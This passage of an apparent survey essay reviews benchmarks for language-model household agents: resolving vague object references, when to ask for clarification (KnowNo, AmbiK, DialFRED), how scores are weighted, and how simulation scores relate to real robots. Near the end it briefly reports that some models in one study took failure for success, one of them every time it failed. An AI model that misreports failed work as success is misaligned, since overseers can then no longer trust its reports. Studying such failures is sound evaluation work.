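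Training data is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because the test can resemble it closely without containing any of the same problems. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains and tests a model on Blocksworld problems from the same generator. It generated 9,132 problems with 3 to 12 blocks and set aside 30% for testing, with the same mix of plan lengths as the rest. A good score on this test shows that the model learned to solve problems of that size, but not that it could solve larger ones, where the scores of Emami and colleagues' small model dropped sharply.

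Memory can also supply a model with solved problems. Li and colleagues stored 50 successful kitchen runs by Qwen3-235B and let the much smaller Qwen3-30B look them up. The smaller model's success rate in the kitchen rose from 27% to 42% with no further training, but the gain came partly from the larger model's work.

A scaffold's effect can also depend on how the model was trained. Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a simulated courier job, scored by profit per hour. Training raised its profit from −3.07 to 5.80, but adding a scaffold with a cheat sheet of lessons lowered it to 5.02. A version trained with summaries of its own history earned 8.27 with the same scaffold. It would be misleading to credit either of the last two scores to the model or the scaffold alone.

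The cleanest way to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the scaffold. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) does this with four models, comparing the plans each model writes itself with those a planner produces from the model's PDDL. Comparing two models takes at least four runs, each model with each scaffold, because a scaffold that greatly helps one model may do nothing for another.

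## What happens when an instruction refers to an object without naming it?

The wording of a task can change the score even when the model and the scaffold stay the same. In PlanBench, each block has its own colour, so "the red block" can mean only one thing. But people at home say things like "put it in the fridge" or "the heated one", and a planner that chooses the right sequence of actions still fails if it picks up the wrong object.

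### Blocks described in words

Winograd's SHRDLU, completed at MIT around 1971, could handle such phrases in typed English conversations about a very small simulated world of blocks, pyramids and a box. It turned each description into a search through its list of facts about the scene. For "a big red block", it looked for anything that was a block, red and big, and any match would do. For "the pyramid", it needed to find one particular pyramid.

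Pronouns required a record of the conversation as well. SHRDLU chose the most plausible referent from the things the user had recently mentioned. In Winograd's sample conversation, the user asks SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it is holding and put "it" into the box. "It" could mean either block, so the program chose the taller one and told the user so. It also kept a history of its orders, so it could work out which block the user had told it to pick up earlier.

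SHRDLU could work out which object an instruction meant because it had a complete and correct list of facts, and because Winograd had written rules for a small vocabulary. Later researchers trained programs on instructions that people wrote in their own words, as Yonatan Bisk and colleagues did for a simulated table of blocks in *Natural Language Communication with Robots* (2016). Their programs could usually tell which block to move, but had more trouble working out where to put it, because people described the destination relative to other blocks. The programs did worst when the blocks were hard to tell apart.

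### Ways of referring to an object

Linguists call the words that pick out an object a *referring expression*. It is explicit if it names the object and implicit if the listener needs context to work out which object it means. Household instructions contain several kinds of referring expression, and the listener needs different information to interpret each one.

| Kind | Example | What the agent needs |
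|---|---|---|
| Name | "the potato" | The meaning of the word |
| Name of a group | "the clothes" | A list of the objects in the room that belong to the group |
| Description | "the blue container" | What the objects look like |
| Function | "something for serving soup" | General knowledge of what objects are for |
| Position | "the cabinet under the sink" | The layout of the room |
| Pronoun | "put it on the table" | What the speaker has just mentioned |
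| Context | "the heated one" | What has happened so far, or what the speaker said earlier |

One instruction can refer to an object indirectly in more than one way. *RoboAgent* gives the example "Rinse off something for serving soup and move it to the table", where the agent first has to decide that a ladle fits the description, and then that "it" means the ladle.

An agent can fail on some kinds of indirect reference and not on others. A model that has read a great deal of text should know what people use to serve soup, but it can't work out from that knowledge which cabinet is under the sink.

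### Did the early ALFRED agents follow the words?

An agent that ignored its instructions would do equally well however people worded them. The first ALFRED agent came close to ignoring them in unfamiliar rooms. *Are you doing what I say?* (Chiang, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agent met 6.9% of goal conditions there on the tasks researchers use during development, and a version that received no words met 6.5%.

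Words helped more in familiar rooms, where the agent completed 3.7% of tasks with both the goal and the directions for each stage, 2.3% with only the directions, 0.1% with only the goal, and none without words. A goal like "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter" was therefore almost no help on its own. Most later tests for language models give only the goal.

Chiang and colleagues also checked whether agents used the right direction at the right time. ALFRED's demonstrations record which direction covers which actions. For each action, the researchers found the word the agent weighted most and checked whether it came from the direction covering that action. They did this for the original agent and for MOCA, a later agent that completed far more tasks.

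| | Right direction, familiar rooms | Right direction, unfamiliar rooms | Tasks completed, familiar rooms | Tasks completed, unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 29% | 33% | – | – |
| First ALFRED agent | 59% | 35% | 3.7% | 0% |
| MOCA | 45% | 44% | 19.2% | 3.8% |

In familiar rooms, MOCA completed five times as many tasks as the original agent, even though it focused on the right direction less often. In unfamiliar rooms, the original agent was barely better than chance at finding its place in the directions. MOCA did somewhat better, but its lead disappeared when the researchers instead measured how strongly each word affected the agent's choice.

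The measure has a weakness, because looking at another direction is not always a mistake. An agent walking to the table may need to read the next direction to know when it has arrived. Chiang and colleagues expected that following the right direction would be the key to success, but their experiments give this little support. When they added a counter to MOCA to track the current direction, MOCA's success rate in familiar rooms rose from 19.2% to 19.5%. When they used the correct position from the demonstrations instead of the agent's own count, the rate fell to 6.2%, possibly because the recorded position no longer fits once the agent strays from the demonstration.

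MOCA and the original agent were small networks trained only on ALFRED's demonstrations. A large language model has learned what words mean before it sees a household task, so it is much more likely to use the words in an instruction. Its performance can therefore drop more when those words become vague.

### References inside a conversation

REI-Bench, a 2025 benchmark made from ALFRED tasks, tests this most directly. REI-Bench argues that ordinary users, especially children and elderly people, often give robots vague instructions, and that the vagueness frequently comes from how they refer to objects. The benchmark puts each instruction inside a conversation and varies how directly the speaker refers to the objects. It combines three levels of indirectness with three kinds of conversation, for nine combinations and 2,700 examples in all.

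For the apple task, a speaker might mention apples on the counter, ask the robot to warm one up, talk about lunch, and then tell it to put "the heated one" in the fridge. The last instruction doesn't contain the word "apple", but the earlier conversation includes everything the robot needs to identify the object.

One of the planners combined Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with SayCan, a method in which the model scores a fixed list of robot skills and picks the best one as the next step. It completed 57.7% of tasks when it received only the instruction. Putting the instruction inside a conversation lowered this to 46.9%, even though the conversation still named the objects. The success rate fell by 16.8 points when the references became less direct, and by another 8.0 points, to about 22%, when they were fully implicit.

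The planner lost about 36 points in total, roughly 11 from having more text to read and 25 from the way the speaker referred to things. If a benchmark had put vague instructions inside long conversations without testing the two changes separately, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the vagueness.

The types of errors also changed, with failures to identify the object rising from 22.6% to 53.9%. Errors in carrying out the plan became less common, but this doesn't mean the planner got better at that. If it never looks for the apple, it can't reach the step where it might forget to open the microwave. The designers report that most failures came from objects missing from the plan, so the model often seems to have left the object out.

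The paper's summary gives the largest drop in success rate as 77.9%. For Llama with SayCan, the rate falls from 57.7% to 22.1%, a drop of about 36 percentage points, or 62% of the original rate. The 77.9% figure may come from a different planner. But it is also exactly the failure rate that corresponds to 22.1% success, so it may measure how often Llama with SayCan failed rather than how much vagueness lowered its success rate.

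REI-Bench has other limits:

- Most of the models are small. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 says little about how the best models of late 2026 handle a pronoun.
- The designers kept only tasks that one small planner had already solved. This helps to isolate the effect of wording, because a chore that was too hard to begin with can't reveal it. But the tasks are easier than ALFRED as a whole, and the percentages don't apply to household tasks in general.
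- A language model wrote the conversations. Children and elderly people may be vague in other ways, for instance by changing their minds or using the wrong word, and a model may handle text written by another model more easily than real speech.

Current models are probably much better at this, since they constantly keep track of who or what a long text refers to, but the recent household results can't show by how much. Huang and colleagues gave each model only 20 ALFRED tasks, so splitting them by wording would leave just a few of each kind. A good test would give a current model the same chores with the object named and unnamed, as REI-Bench does.

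### The same chores in other words

EB-ALFRED has scores for more models, including larger ones, and its sets allow some comparison between types of wording. The common-sense set consists mostly of base tasks that GPT-4o reworded to refer to objects by function, while the visual and spatial sets refer to objects by appearance and position.

*BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the success rates of six of them, the average of all 12, and the rates of RoboAgent's small model.

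| Model | Base | Common sense | Visual | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 66% | 60% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 68% | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 54% | 46% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38% | 34% | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Average of 12 models | 49.5% | 45.2% | 42.3% | 39.0% |
| RoboAgent (trained on ALFRED) | 72% | 48% | 78% | 60% |

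On average, the 12 models scored about 4 points lower on the common-sense set than on the base set, a difference of two tasks out of 50. Ten of the 12 did worse, one did equally well and one did better, so the gap is probably not due to chance variation in individual models' performance. But all the models faced the same 50 tasks. If GPT-4o's rewriting changed the meaning of two instructions, that alone could produce a gap of this size for nearly every model.

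A four-point loss is far smaller than the 25 points that Llama and SayCan lost in REI-Bench. The models differ, but so does the difficulty of the references. In EB-ALFRED, the model has a list of every permitted action, with the objects named. If the instruction asks for something that keeps food fresh for days, the model can pick the refrigerator from the list, and general knowledge is usually enough to make that choice. In REI-Bench, the model needs the conversation to identify "the heated one", because general knowledge about kitchens can't tell it which object is meant.

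The complex set supports this reading. For that set, GPT-4o kept the object names in the instructions and added context around them. The 12 models averaged 52.8%, slightly better than on the base set, so a sentence or so of extra text around a clear instruction doesn't seem to hurt them.

The gaps are larger for the visual set (7 points) and the spatial set (more than 10), but they are harder to interpret because these sets contain different chores. GPT-4o did no worse on the visual set when it received no images, so colour can't have decided most of its attempts. Many rooms may have only one sensible container, whatever its colour. Harder chores, or vague words such as "container" where the checker requires a particular kind of object, would explain the visual set's gap at least as well as a failure to find the blue container.

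Describing an object by its position is a more plausible source of trouble. EB-ALFRED numbers duplicate objects, so a model asked to use the cabinet under the sink has to choose between entries such as "Cabinet_2" and "Cabinet_3". The numbers don't indicate where the cabinets are, so the model has to go and look, or guess. Eleven of the 12 models did worse on the spatial set than on the base set, and the other did equally well. To confirm that wording is the cause, someone would have to run the same tasks with the right cabinet's number in the instruction.

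Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores barely change between sets. This could mean that wording matters less to stronger models, but the scores of InternVL3-78B, an open model that completed only 38% of the base tasks, also change little. With 50 tasks per set, a single model's pattern is weak evidence.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether memory helps. Their scaffold records what the agent has done in the current task, where it has seen objects in earlier tasks, and lessons from past successes and failures. After a failed task, the agent tries again with feedback to learn more from it, but only the first attempt counts towards the score. The table shows the average success rate of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

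| | Base | Common sense | Visual | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the memory | 68.7% | 61.3% | 54.7% | 54.0% |
| With the memory | 82.7% | 76.7% | 66.0% | 69.3% |

Performance on every set improved by 11 to 15 points, so the gaps between the sets stayed about the same. A better record of past experience doesn't remove whatever makes the visual and spatial tasks harder for these models.

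RoboAgent's model shows the effect of wording most clearly. It matched the best general model on the base set and beat all of them on the visual set, but its score fell by 24 points on the common-sense set. That set contains mostly the same chores as the base set, so the model could evidently do many of them but was confused by the descriptions. To prevent this, its developers had used a language model to write several descriptive phrases for each type of object, and replaced the names with these phrases in part of the training data. They note that EB-ALFRED includes referring expressions that rarely appear in their training set. Another trained model in their comparison, WAP, lost only four points, so training on ALFRED doesn't always have this effect.

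### Working out the reference before planning

REI-Bench proposes a simple remedy. The model first reads the conversation and writes out what the speaker wants as one clear instruction, such as "put the heated apple in the fridge", and then plans from that instruction. In the paper's tests, this worked better than warning the model about vague references, asking it to reason step by step, or showing it solved examples.

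Restating the instruction plausibly helps because the model then has to work out what "the heated one" means only once. Otherwise, SayCan's model has to work it out again at every step while also choosing the next skill. But even a perfect restatement only gives the planner the bare instruction, so Llama and SayCan would probably not do much better than the 57.7% they achieved with that instruction.

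This remedy works when the missing information is in the conversation, but for "pick up the clothes from the floor" it is in the room. *HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks there first. One call to a language model produces a short query for the missing information, in this case "clothes". The software looks this up in a map of the room or in the current camera image and returns the matching objects, perhaps a shirt and a pair of jeans. A second call rewrites the instruction as separate ones, such as "Pick up the shirt", and a third turns each of these into commands for the robot. Splitting up the work is meant to let models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters do the planning, so that they can run on the robot itself.

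The query has to be broad enough to find everything. Korchemnyi and colleagues want the model to shorten "toys of all colors" to "toys", because the software that searches the image works better with the simpler word. The shorter query still finds the right toys here, but if the instruction were to pick up the red toys, "toys" would return toys of every colour, and the second call would have to pick out the red ones.

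RoboAgent waits to choose an object until it sees a suitable one. It searches the kitchen for "something for serving soup", and one part of the system checks each new image for an object that fits. Once it finds a ladle, the system plans the remaining steps using the name "ladle". This avoids choosing an object that the room may not contain, but the agent may settle for the first thing that roughly fits the phrase.

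All three methods share a weakness with LLM+P, in which a planner can correctly solve the wrong problem. If the model wrongly restates "the heated one" as "the heated potato", the agent will find the potato, carry it to the fridge and put it in. The simulator's replies won't reveal the mistake, because every command worked.

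## What happens when an instruction can be read in more than one way?

Suppose someone asks a robot to bring the mug, and there is a blue one and a white one on the counter. If the person has just been talking about the blue mug, the context shows they mean that one. In all of REI-Bench's conversations, context identifies the object this way. If neither the conversation nor the room shows which mug they mean, the instruction is ambiguous, and the robot has to guess or ask.

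"Pick up the cup" is clear in a kitchen with one cup but can be ambiguous in a kitchen with several. If a robot can look first, as Korchemnyi and colleagues' system does, it doesn't need to ask which clothes are on the floor.

ALFRED can't show whether an agent handles ambiguity well, because the agent can't ask questions and the goal conditions encode a single reading of each instruction. The conditions require only an object of the right type, so an agent choosing between two mugs normally passes with either one. When the choice is between two kinds of lamp, as in some of the LoTa-Bench failures, only one passes, and picking the right one is a matter of luck.

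### AmbiK's pairs of kitchen tasks

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks to test whether a model asks for clarification when it should. The tasks in each pair share a list of objects, about 23 on average, and differ by a detail or so. Language models drafted the tasks, and people selected and corrected them. *AmbiK* has no simulator, so it tests only what the model would do next.

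They count an instruction as ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. They sort the ambiguous tasks by the kind of knowledge that would settle the choice:

| Type | Share of pairs | Example of what the instruction leaves open | What a good robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Whether chopped vegetables go in the large or the small mixing bowl | Asks |
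| Common-sense knowledge | 42.5% | Whether "two eggs" for the blender means chicken or goose eggs | Usually takes the chicken eggs without asking |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate to use for buffalo wings | Usually takes a microwave-safe plate without asking |

Most people would know the answer in the last two types, so only the preference tasks are strictly ambiguous. A model has to ask about those but not the others. Even the preference tasks are open to dispute. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) reused 171 of these pairs but left out those that involved interchangeable tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one. That rule would probably exclude one of Ivanova and colleagues' examples, in which the robot should ask whether to pour coffee into a ceramic or a glass mug.

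### KnowNo: asking when more than one action passes

Most of the methods that Ivanova and colleagues tested build on KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo then works as follows:

1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
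2. The model chooses a letter, and the software records the probability it gave to each one. (Comparing letters avoids a problem with comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.)
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among the remaining options. The person stops the robot if the right one is missing.

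The threshold comes from *calibration cases*, which are earlier situations where people have marked the right action. For each case, the software computes a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely. For $N$ cases and an accepted error rate $\varepsilon$, the software sorts the scores and takes the one in position

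$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. With 99 cases and an error rate of 15%, $k = 100 \times 0.85 = 85$. Suppose that the 85th smallest score is 0.8. The software then keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both pass and the robot asks. If it gives 0.9 to the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead.

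This guarantees that the right action will be among the remaining options at least 85% of the time, as long as the new situation comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration cases. Its nonconformity score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs, so it falls in the lowest 85 places 85% of the time. Whenever it does, the right action passes the threshold.

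The 85% is an average over all possible sets of 99 cases. For any one set, the true rate would typically be between about 78% and 91%. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 cases and a somewhat stricter threshold, which gives a 99% chance that the rate reaches their target.

The guarantee depends on the new situations resembling the calibration cases, so a threshold set in one kitchen may not work in a hospital. It also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly, that the description of the scene is accurate and that the robot's actions work. It holds even with a poor model, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. At about the same rate of correct plans, GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases and a version of Google's PaLM 2 in 67%.

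In Ren and colleagues' test with a real robot in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct action 62% of the time without help and 87% of the time with KnowNo. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their combined probability was high enough, also reached 87%, but the robot asked for help in 81% of cases with that method and 67% with KnowNo.

The guarantee covers all instructions together, so if 85% of instructions are clear and 15% are ambiguous, a robot could get every clear one right, guess wrongly on every ambiguous one, and still meet the target. Meeting the target therefore doesn't show that the robot asks at the right moments.

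### How the methods did on AmbiK

Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two variants of it: LAP, which also considers whether each action is possible and safe, and LofreeCP, which replaces the model's probabilities with how often the model gives each answer when asked repeatedly. They also tried a method they call Binary, in which the model labels its own chosen action "certain" or "uncertain". The table shows how often the robot would have asked for help. Ideally, it would ask about every preference task and almost nothing else.

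| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, all models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The type of task made almost no difference. GPT-4 with LofreeCP even asked slightly less often about preferences than about clear tasks. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the GPT models gave one option a far higher probability than the others, so usually only that option passed.

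They also counted how often the method kept more options for the ambiguous task in each pair than for the clear one. Llama 3 with LofreeCP did best, at 44%. That looks more encouraging than the table, but it doesn't show how often the method kept more options for the clear task instead. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the help rates, since GPT-3.5 with KnowNo scored 27% even though it never kept enough options to ask a question.

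KnowNo's failure here isn't due to a faulty copy of the method, since it succeeded 79% of the time when Ivanova and colleagues ran it on Ren and colleagues' own kitchen tasks, in line with the original results. Those tasks have only one step and three or four objects. The models in both studies are also years old, so these results are better evidence of how hard AmbiK's distinctions are than of how well current models perform.

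### Letting the agent talk to someone

Two extensions of ALFRED-style tasks add a dialogue partner for the agent. In *DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022), an agent working on a short task, such as opening the microwave, can ask where an object is, what it looks like, or which way to turn. A program with access to the state of the simulated room answers from templates, such as "The knife is silver and made of metal".

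Gao and colleagues trained one network to ask the questions and another to act. During training, the questioner earned 1 point for a completed task and lost 0.05 for each question, 0.1 for a question the program couldn't answer and 0.01 for each step. The table shows the results in unfamiliar rooms.

| How the agent gets answers | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 18.3% |
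| Random questions | 0.81 | 27.9% |
| All possible answers at the start | 3.24 | 32.0% |
| Trained to ask at the start only | 0.37 | 32.7% |
| Trained to ask, with a chance every five steps | 0.71 | 33.6% |
| Trained to ask, with a chance at every step and smaller penalties | 21.39 | 34.7% |

Asking an average of less than one well-chosen question per task nearly doubled the success rate. Asking roughly 30 times as many questions raised it by only one more percentage point, which few users would think worth the trouble.

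Most of this gain probably has little to do with ambiguity. About 65% of the trained agent's questions were about where something was, and 21% were about which way to turn. An agent that searched well could find out both without asking. Only by asking about appearance, as it did in 14% of its questions, can the agent learn which of two knives the person means.

In *TEACh*, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) recorded pairs of people talking freely in the same simulator. The Commander knew the task and could look up where objects were, but couldn't touch anything. The Follower could act but didn't know the task, and could ask anything by text chat. The tasks ranged from making coffee to preparing breakfast. The collection has 3,047 sessions, with an average of about 14 messages and 131 actions by the Follower in each.

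In two of TEACh's three tests, the agent reads what the people wrote and must carry out the actions without asking questions of its own. The trained agents completed at most 10% of the shorter segments and at most about 1% of the full sessions. An agent that saw the images but none of the words did almost as well on the segments. In the third test, programs play both roles. Programs with hand-written rules completed 24% of the tasks, but the Commander dictated each action. Deitke and colleagues report that a trained Follower with a simple Commander completed almost none.

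TEACh shows how people use conversation to get a chore done, but it doesn't measure how much the Follower's questions helped. Measuring that would require comparing these pairs with pairs in which the Follower couldn't write.

### Agents that ask too seldom or too often

More recent work tests whether language models ask for clarification without special training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) removed the object or the destination from about half of the goals in a set of ALFWorld tasks, leaving goals like "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks for clarification of such a goal, it receives the full goal and continues. At every step, the model rates how incomplete the request is from 0 to 1, and it has to ask if the rating is 0.5 or higher.

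| Model | Incomplete goals it asked about | Questions that concerned an incomplete goal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 48% | 94% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 93% | 59% | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 61% | 74% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 56% | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 71% | 0.72 |

GPT-5.1 seldom asked unnecessary questions but missed about half of the incomplete goals. DeepSeek's model caught nearly all of them but, assuming half the goals were incomplete, also asked about roughly 64% of the complete ones. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist the same person over time, calls these faults under-asking and over-asking.

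The F1 score, which combines the first two columns, makes some of these results look stronger than they are. An agent that asked about every goal would catch all the incomplete ones, and half of its questions would be justified, which gives an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5 score below that, and GLM-4.7 matches it.

The ratings also mean different things for different models, so a threshold that suits one can work badly for another. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of the incomplete goals. DeepSeek's model still asked about 98% of them, and it asked far fewer unnecessary questions than before.

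I'm not sure that every missed goal in this test is a mistake. Someone who says "put a mug somewhere" may well mean that any place will do. If so, a model that picks a shelf has understood the request, even though the test counts its silence as an error.

The evidence on the newest models comes from computer tasks instead of household ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users leave out some of their requirements. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of all 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant.

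Even when an agent asked about a missing requirement on an information task, it went on to meet that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. In one typical failure, agents asked users which year they meant. The users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed.

### What a score should reward

Researchers have combined several measures to evaluate agents, because scoring only completed tasks gives agents no reason to limit their questions. Scoring only the questions would reward an agent that asks the right ones and then fails the task.

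Some tests keep ALFRED's goal conditions but let the agent ask which reading is intended. In *ZeroHero* (2026), a variant of ALFWorld gives instructions that name the type of object but leave out the destination, the treatment and quantity, or all of these. The agent can type its own questions, up to a fixed limit, so it is fair to accept only one reading as correct.

Other tests evaluate the question itself. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of smart-home tasks, uses a language model as the judge. A question passes if it asks for information that is still missing, such as which device to control, and fails if it repeats something the user has said or is as broad as "What do you want to do?". It's harder to decide which specific question is the right one. When Gao and colleagues had two people choose a question for the same task, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.13 on a scale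 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). AmbiK includes a reference question for each pair, but Ivanova and colleagues didn't use these questions to score the methods.

None of these measures separates a harmless mistake from a dangerous one. Bringing the wrong mug and putting a metal bowl in the microwave both count as one failed task. Derner instead gives each combination of instruction and response a cost:

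| Response | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates how likely each kind of instruction is and chooses the response with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose it thinks an instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise ambiguous. The expected penalty is $5(1-p)$ for acting and $p$ for asking, so the robot should act only if $p > 5/6$, or about 83%. If the instruction might be unsafe rather than ambiguous, the robot should act only if $p > 18/19$, or about 95%.

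The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. Suppose that 80 of 100 instructions are clear, that 20 have two equally likely readings, and that the person's answers always show which reading is meant. The reward in this table uses DialFRED's penalty for questions but ignores its penalty for steps.

| Agent | Tasks done as intended | Questions | DialFRED-style reward per task | Derner's cost per task |
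|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Always asks | 100 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Asks about half of the ambiguous ones | 95 | 10 | 0.945 | 0.50 |
| Asks about exactly the ambiguous ones | 100 | 20 | 0.99 | 0 |

Under DialFRED's reward, the agent that always asks for clarification scores slightly higher than the agent that asks on half of the ambiguous instructions. Under Derner's penalties, it scores well below that agent. If only completed tasks count, the agent that always asks ties with the perfect agent.

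Derner tested the method on the written decisions of three small current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, with no robot involved. The method fits its probability estimates to labelled household instructions and needs eleven model calls per decision. Its average penalty per household instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler approaches, one of which stated the penalties in the prompt. It never acted on the 142 unsafe instructions. The method carried over only partly to a factory cell and a delivery robot, where its penalty was significantly lower than that of the simpler approaches in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher.

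The penalties reflect Derner's judgment of how bad each mistake is, and users may disagree. For someone who finds unnecessary questions twice as annoying as Derner does, the robot should act once it is about 71% sure that an instruction is clear, instead of 83%.

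## Do scores in simulation predict what a robot can do?

In most of the tests described so far, the simulator handles the physical work. When an agent issues the command "pick up the mug", the simulator checks a few conditions and puts the mug in the agent's hand. The best current models plan household tasks much better than they control a simulated arm, and in trials on real robots, correct plans have failed when the robot tried to carry them out. No published study seems to have tested whether a model's household-planning score predicts how well a robot would perform using that model.

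### What the simulator does for the agent

ALFWorld and EB-ALFRED leave out many of the ways a robot can fail when it picks up and carries a mug. A real robot has to choose where to grip the mug, bring its fingers there without knocking it over, and squeeze hard enough to hold it. It then has to move its arm past cupboard doors and taps without hitting them, and the mug may still slip.

Actions in these tests also either succeed completely or change nothing. A real robot can leave a fridge door half open or a mug on its side at the edge of the shelf. A planner that can describe a door only as "open" or "closed" cannot represent one that is half open.

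Small failure rates compound over a series of commands, as they do over the steps of a long Blocksworld plan. If a robot carried out each of the 15 or so EB-ALFRED commands for the heated apple correctly 95% of the time, it would finish the task $0.95^{15} \approx 46\%$ of the time, even with a perfect plan. At 99% per command, it would finish 86% of the time. Retrying would help only when the mistake is reversible.

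Some commands are also much harder for a robot than others. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment of robots for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. In ALFWorld, going to the countertop and taking the glass each take one command.

Simulators can also be paused to give a model time to compute its next command, as in *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study by Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026). Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models managed less than one. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in every trial with a simulated robot but took 30 to 150 seconds to answer each request. The other models in that study sometimes mistook failure for success, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so every time it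 failed. ALFWorld can't test for this weakness because the game announces when the goal is met.

### Planning and arm control in the same models

In early 2025, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed only 28.9% of EmbodiedBench's arm-control tasks, about half its success rate on EB-ALFRED. No other model they tested did better with the arm.

The October 2026 Embodied Agent Arena allows the same comparison for newer models. Its 182 manipulation tasks, drawn from 13 collections, include stacking cubes, inserting a peg and rearranging things in a simulated kitchen. Huang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task.

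| Model | Planning (157 tasks) | Manipulation (182 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 19.1% | 11.0% |

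Opus led in manipulation but was 32 points behind Astra in planning. It completed 11 more manipulation tasks than Astra, and six of that difference came from the VIMA-Bench collection, where Opus completed all ten tasks and Astra completed four. VIMA-Bench gives the model ready-made pick-and-place actions, so Opus's advantage there has little to do with fine control of the arm. Opus's lead over Gemini 4 Argon depends on the mix of tasks. One collection, RoboTwin, supplies 50 of the 182 tasks, and Opus completed 23 of them to Gemini's 14. When Huang and colleagues gave all 13 collections equal weight, Gemini led by 47.4% to 44.5%.

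Opus's frequent code errors probably lowered its planning score more than its manipulation score, because it likely had more rounds to recover from a failed program in the manipulation tasks. Most planning tasks allowed eight rounds. The manipulation tasks used each collection's own control loop, and the limits that Huang and colleagues list for DeepSeek's model range from 16 to 40 rounds. Some manipulation settings, such as how often a model received new images, also varied between batches of runs. The table therefore doesn't establish that Opus has the best physical skills, but it does suggest that Opus is much closer to Astra at controlling an arm than at planning.

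The two parts also test different things. In one manipulation task, DeepSeek's model brought the gripper within 2.8 mm of its chosen point above a sphere but never grasped the sphere, which had rolled or slid away. Opus checked that it had a grip before moving on, and completed the task. Opus failed another task, plugging in a charger, which required an accuracy of 5 mm and about 11 degrees. Nothing in ALFRED or ALFWorld corresponds to either task.

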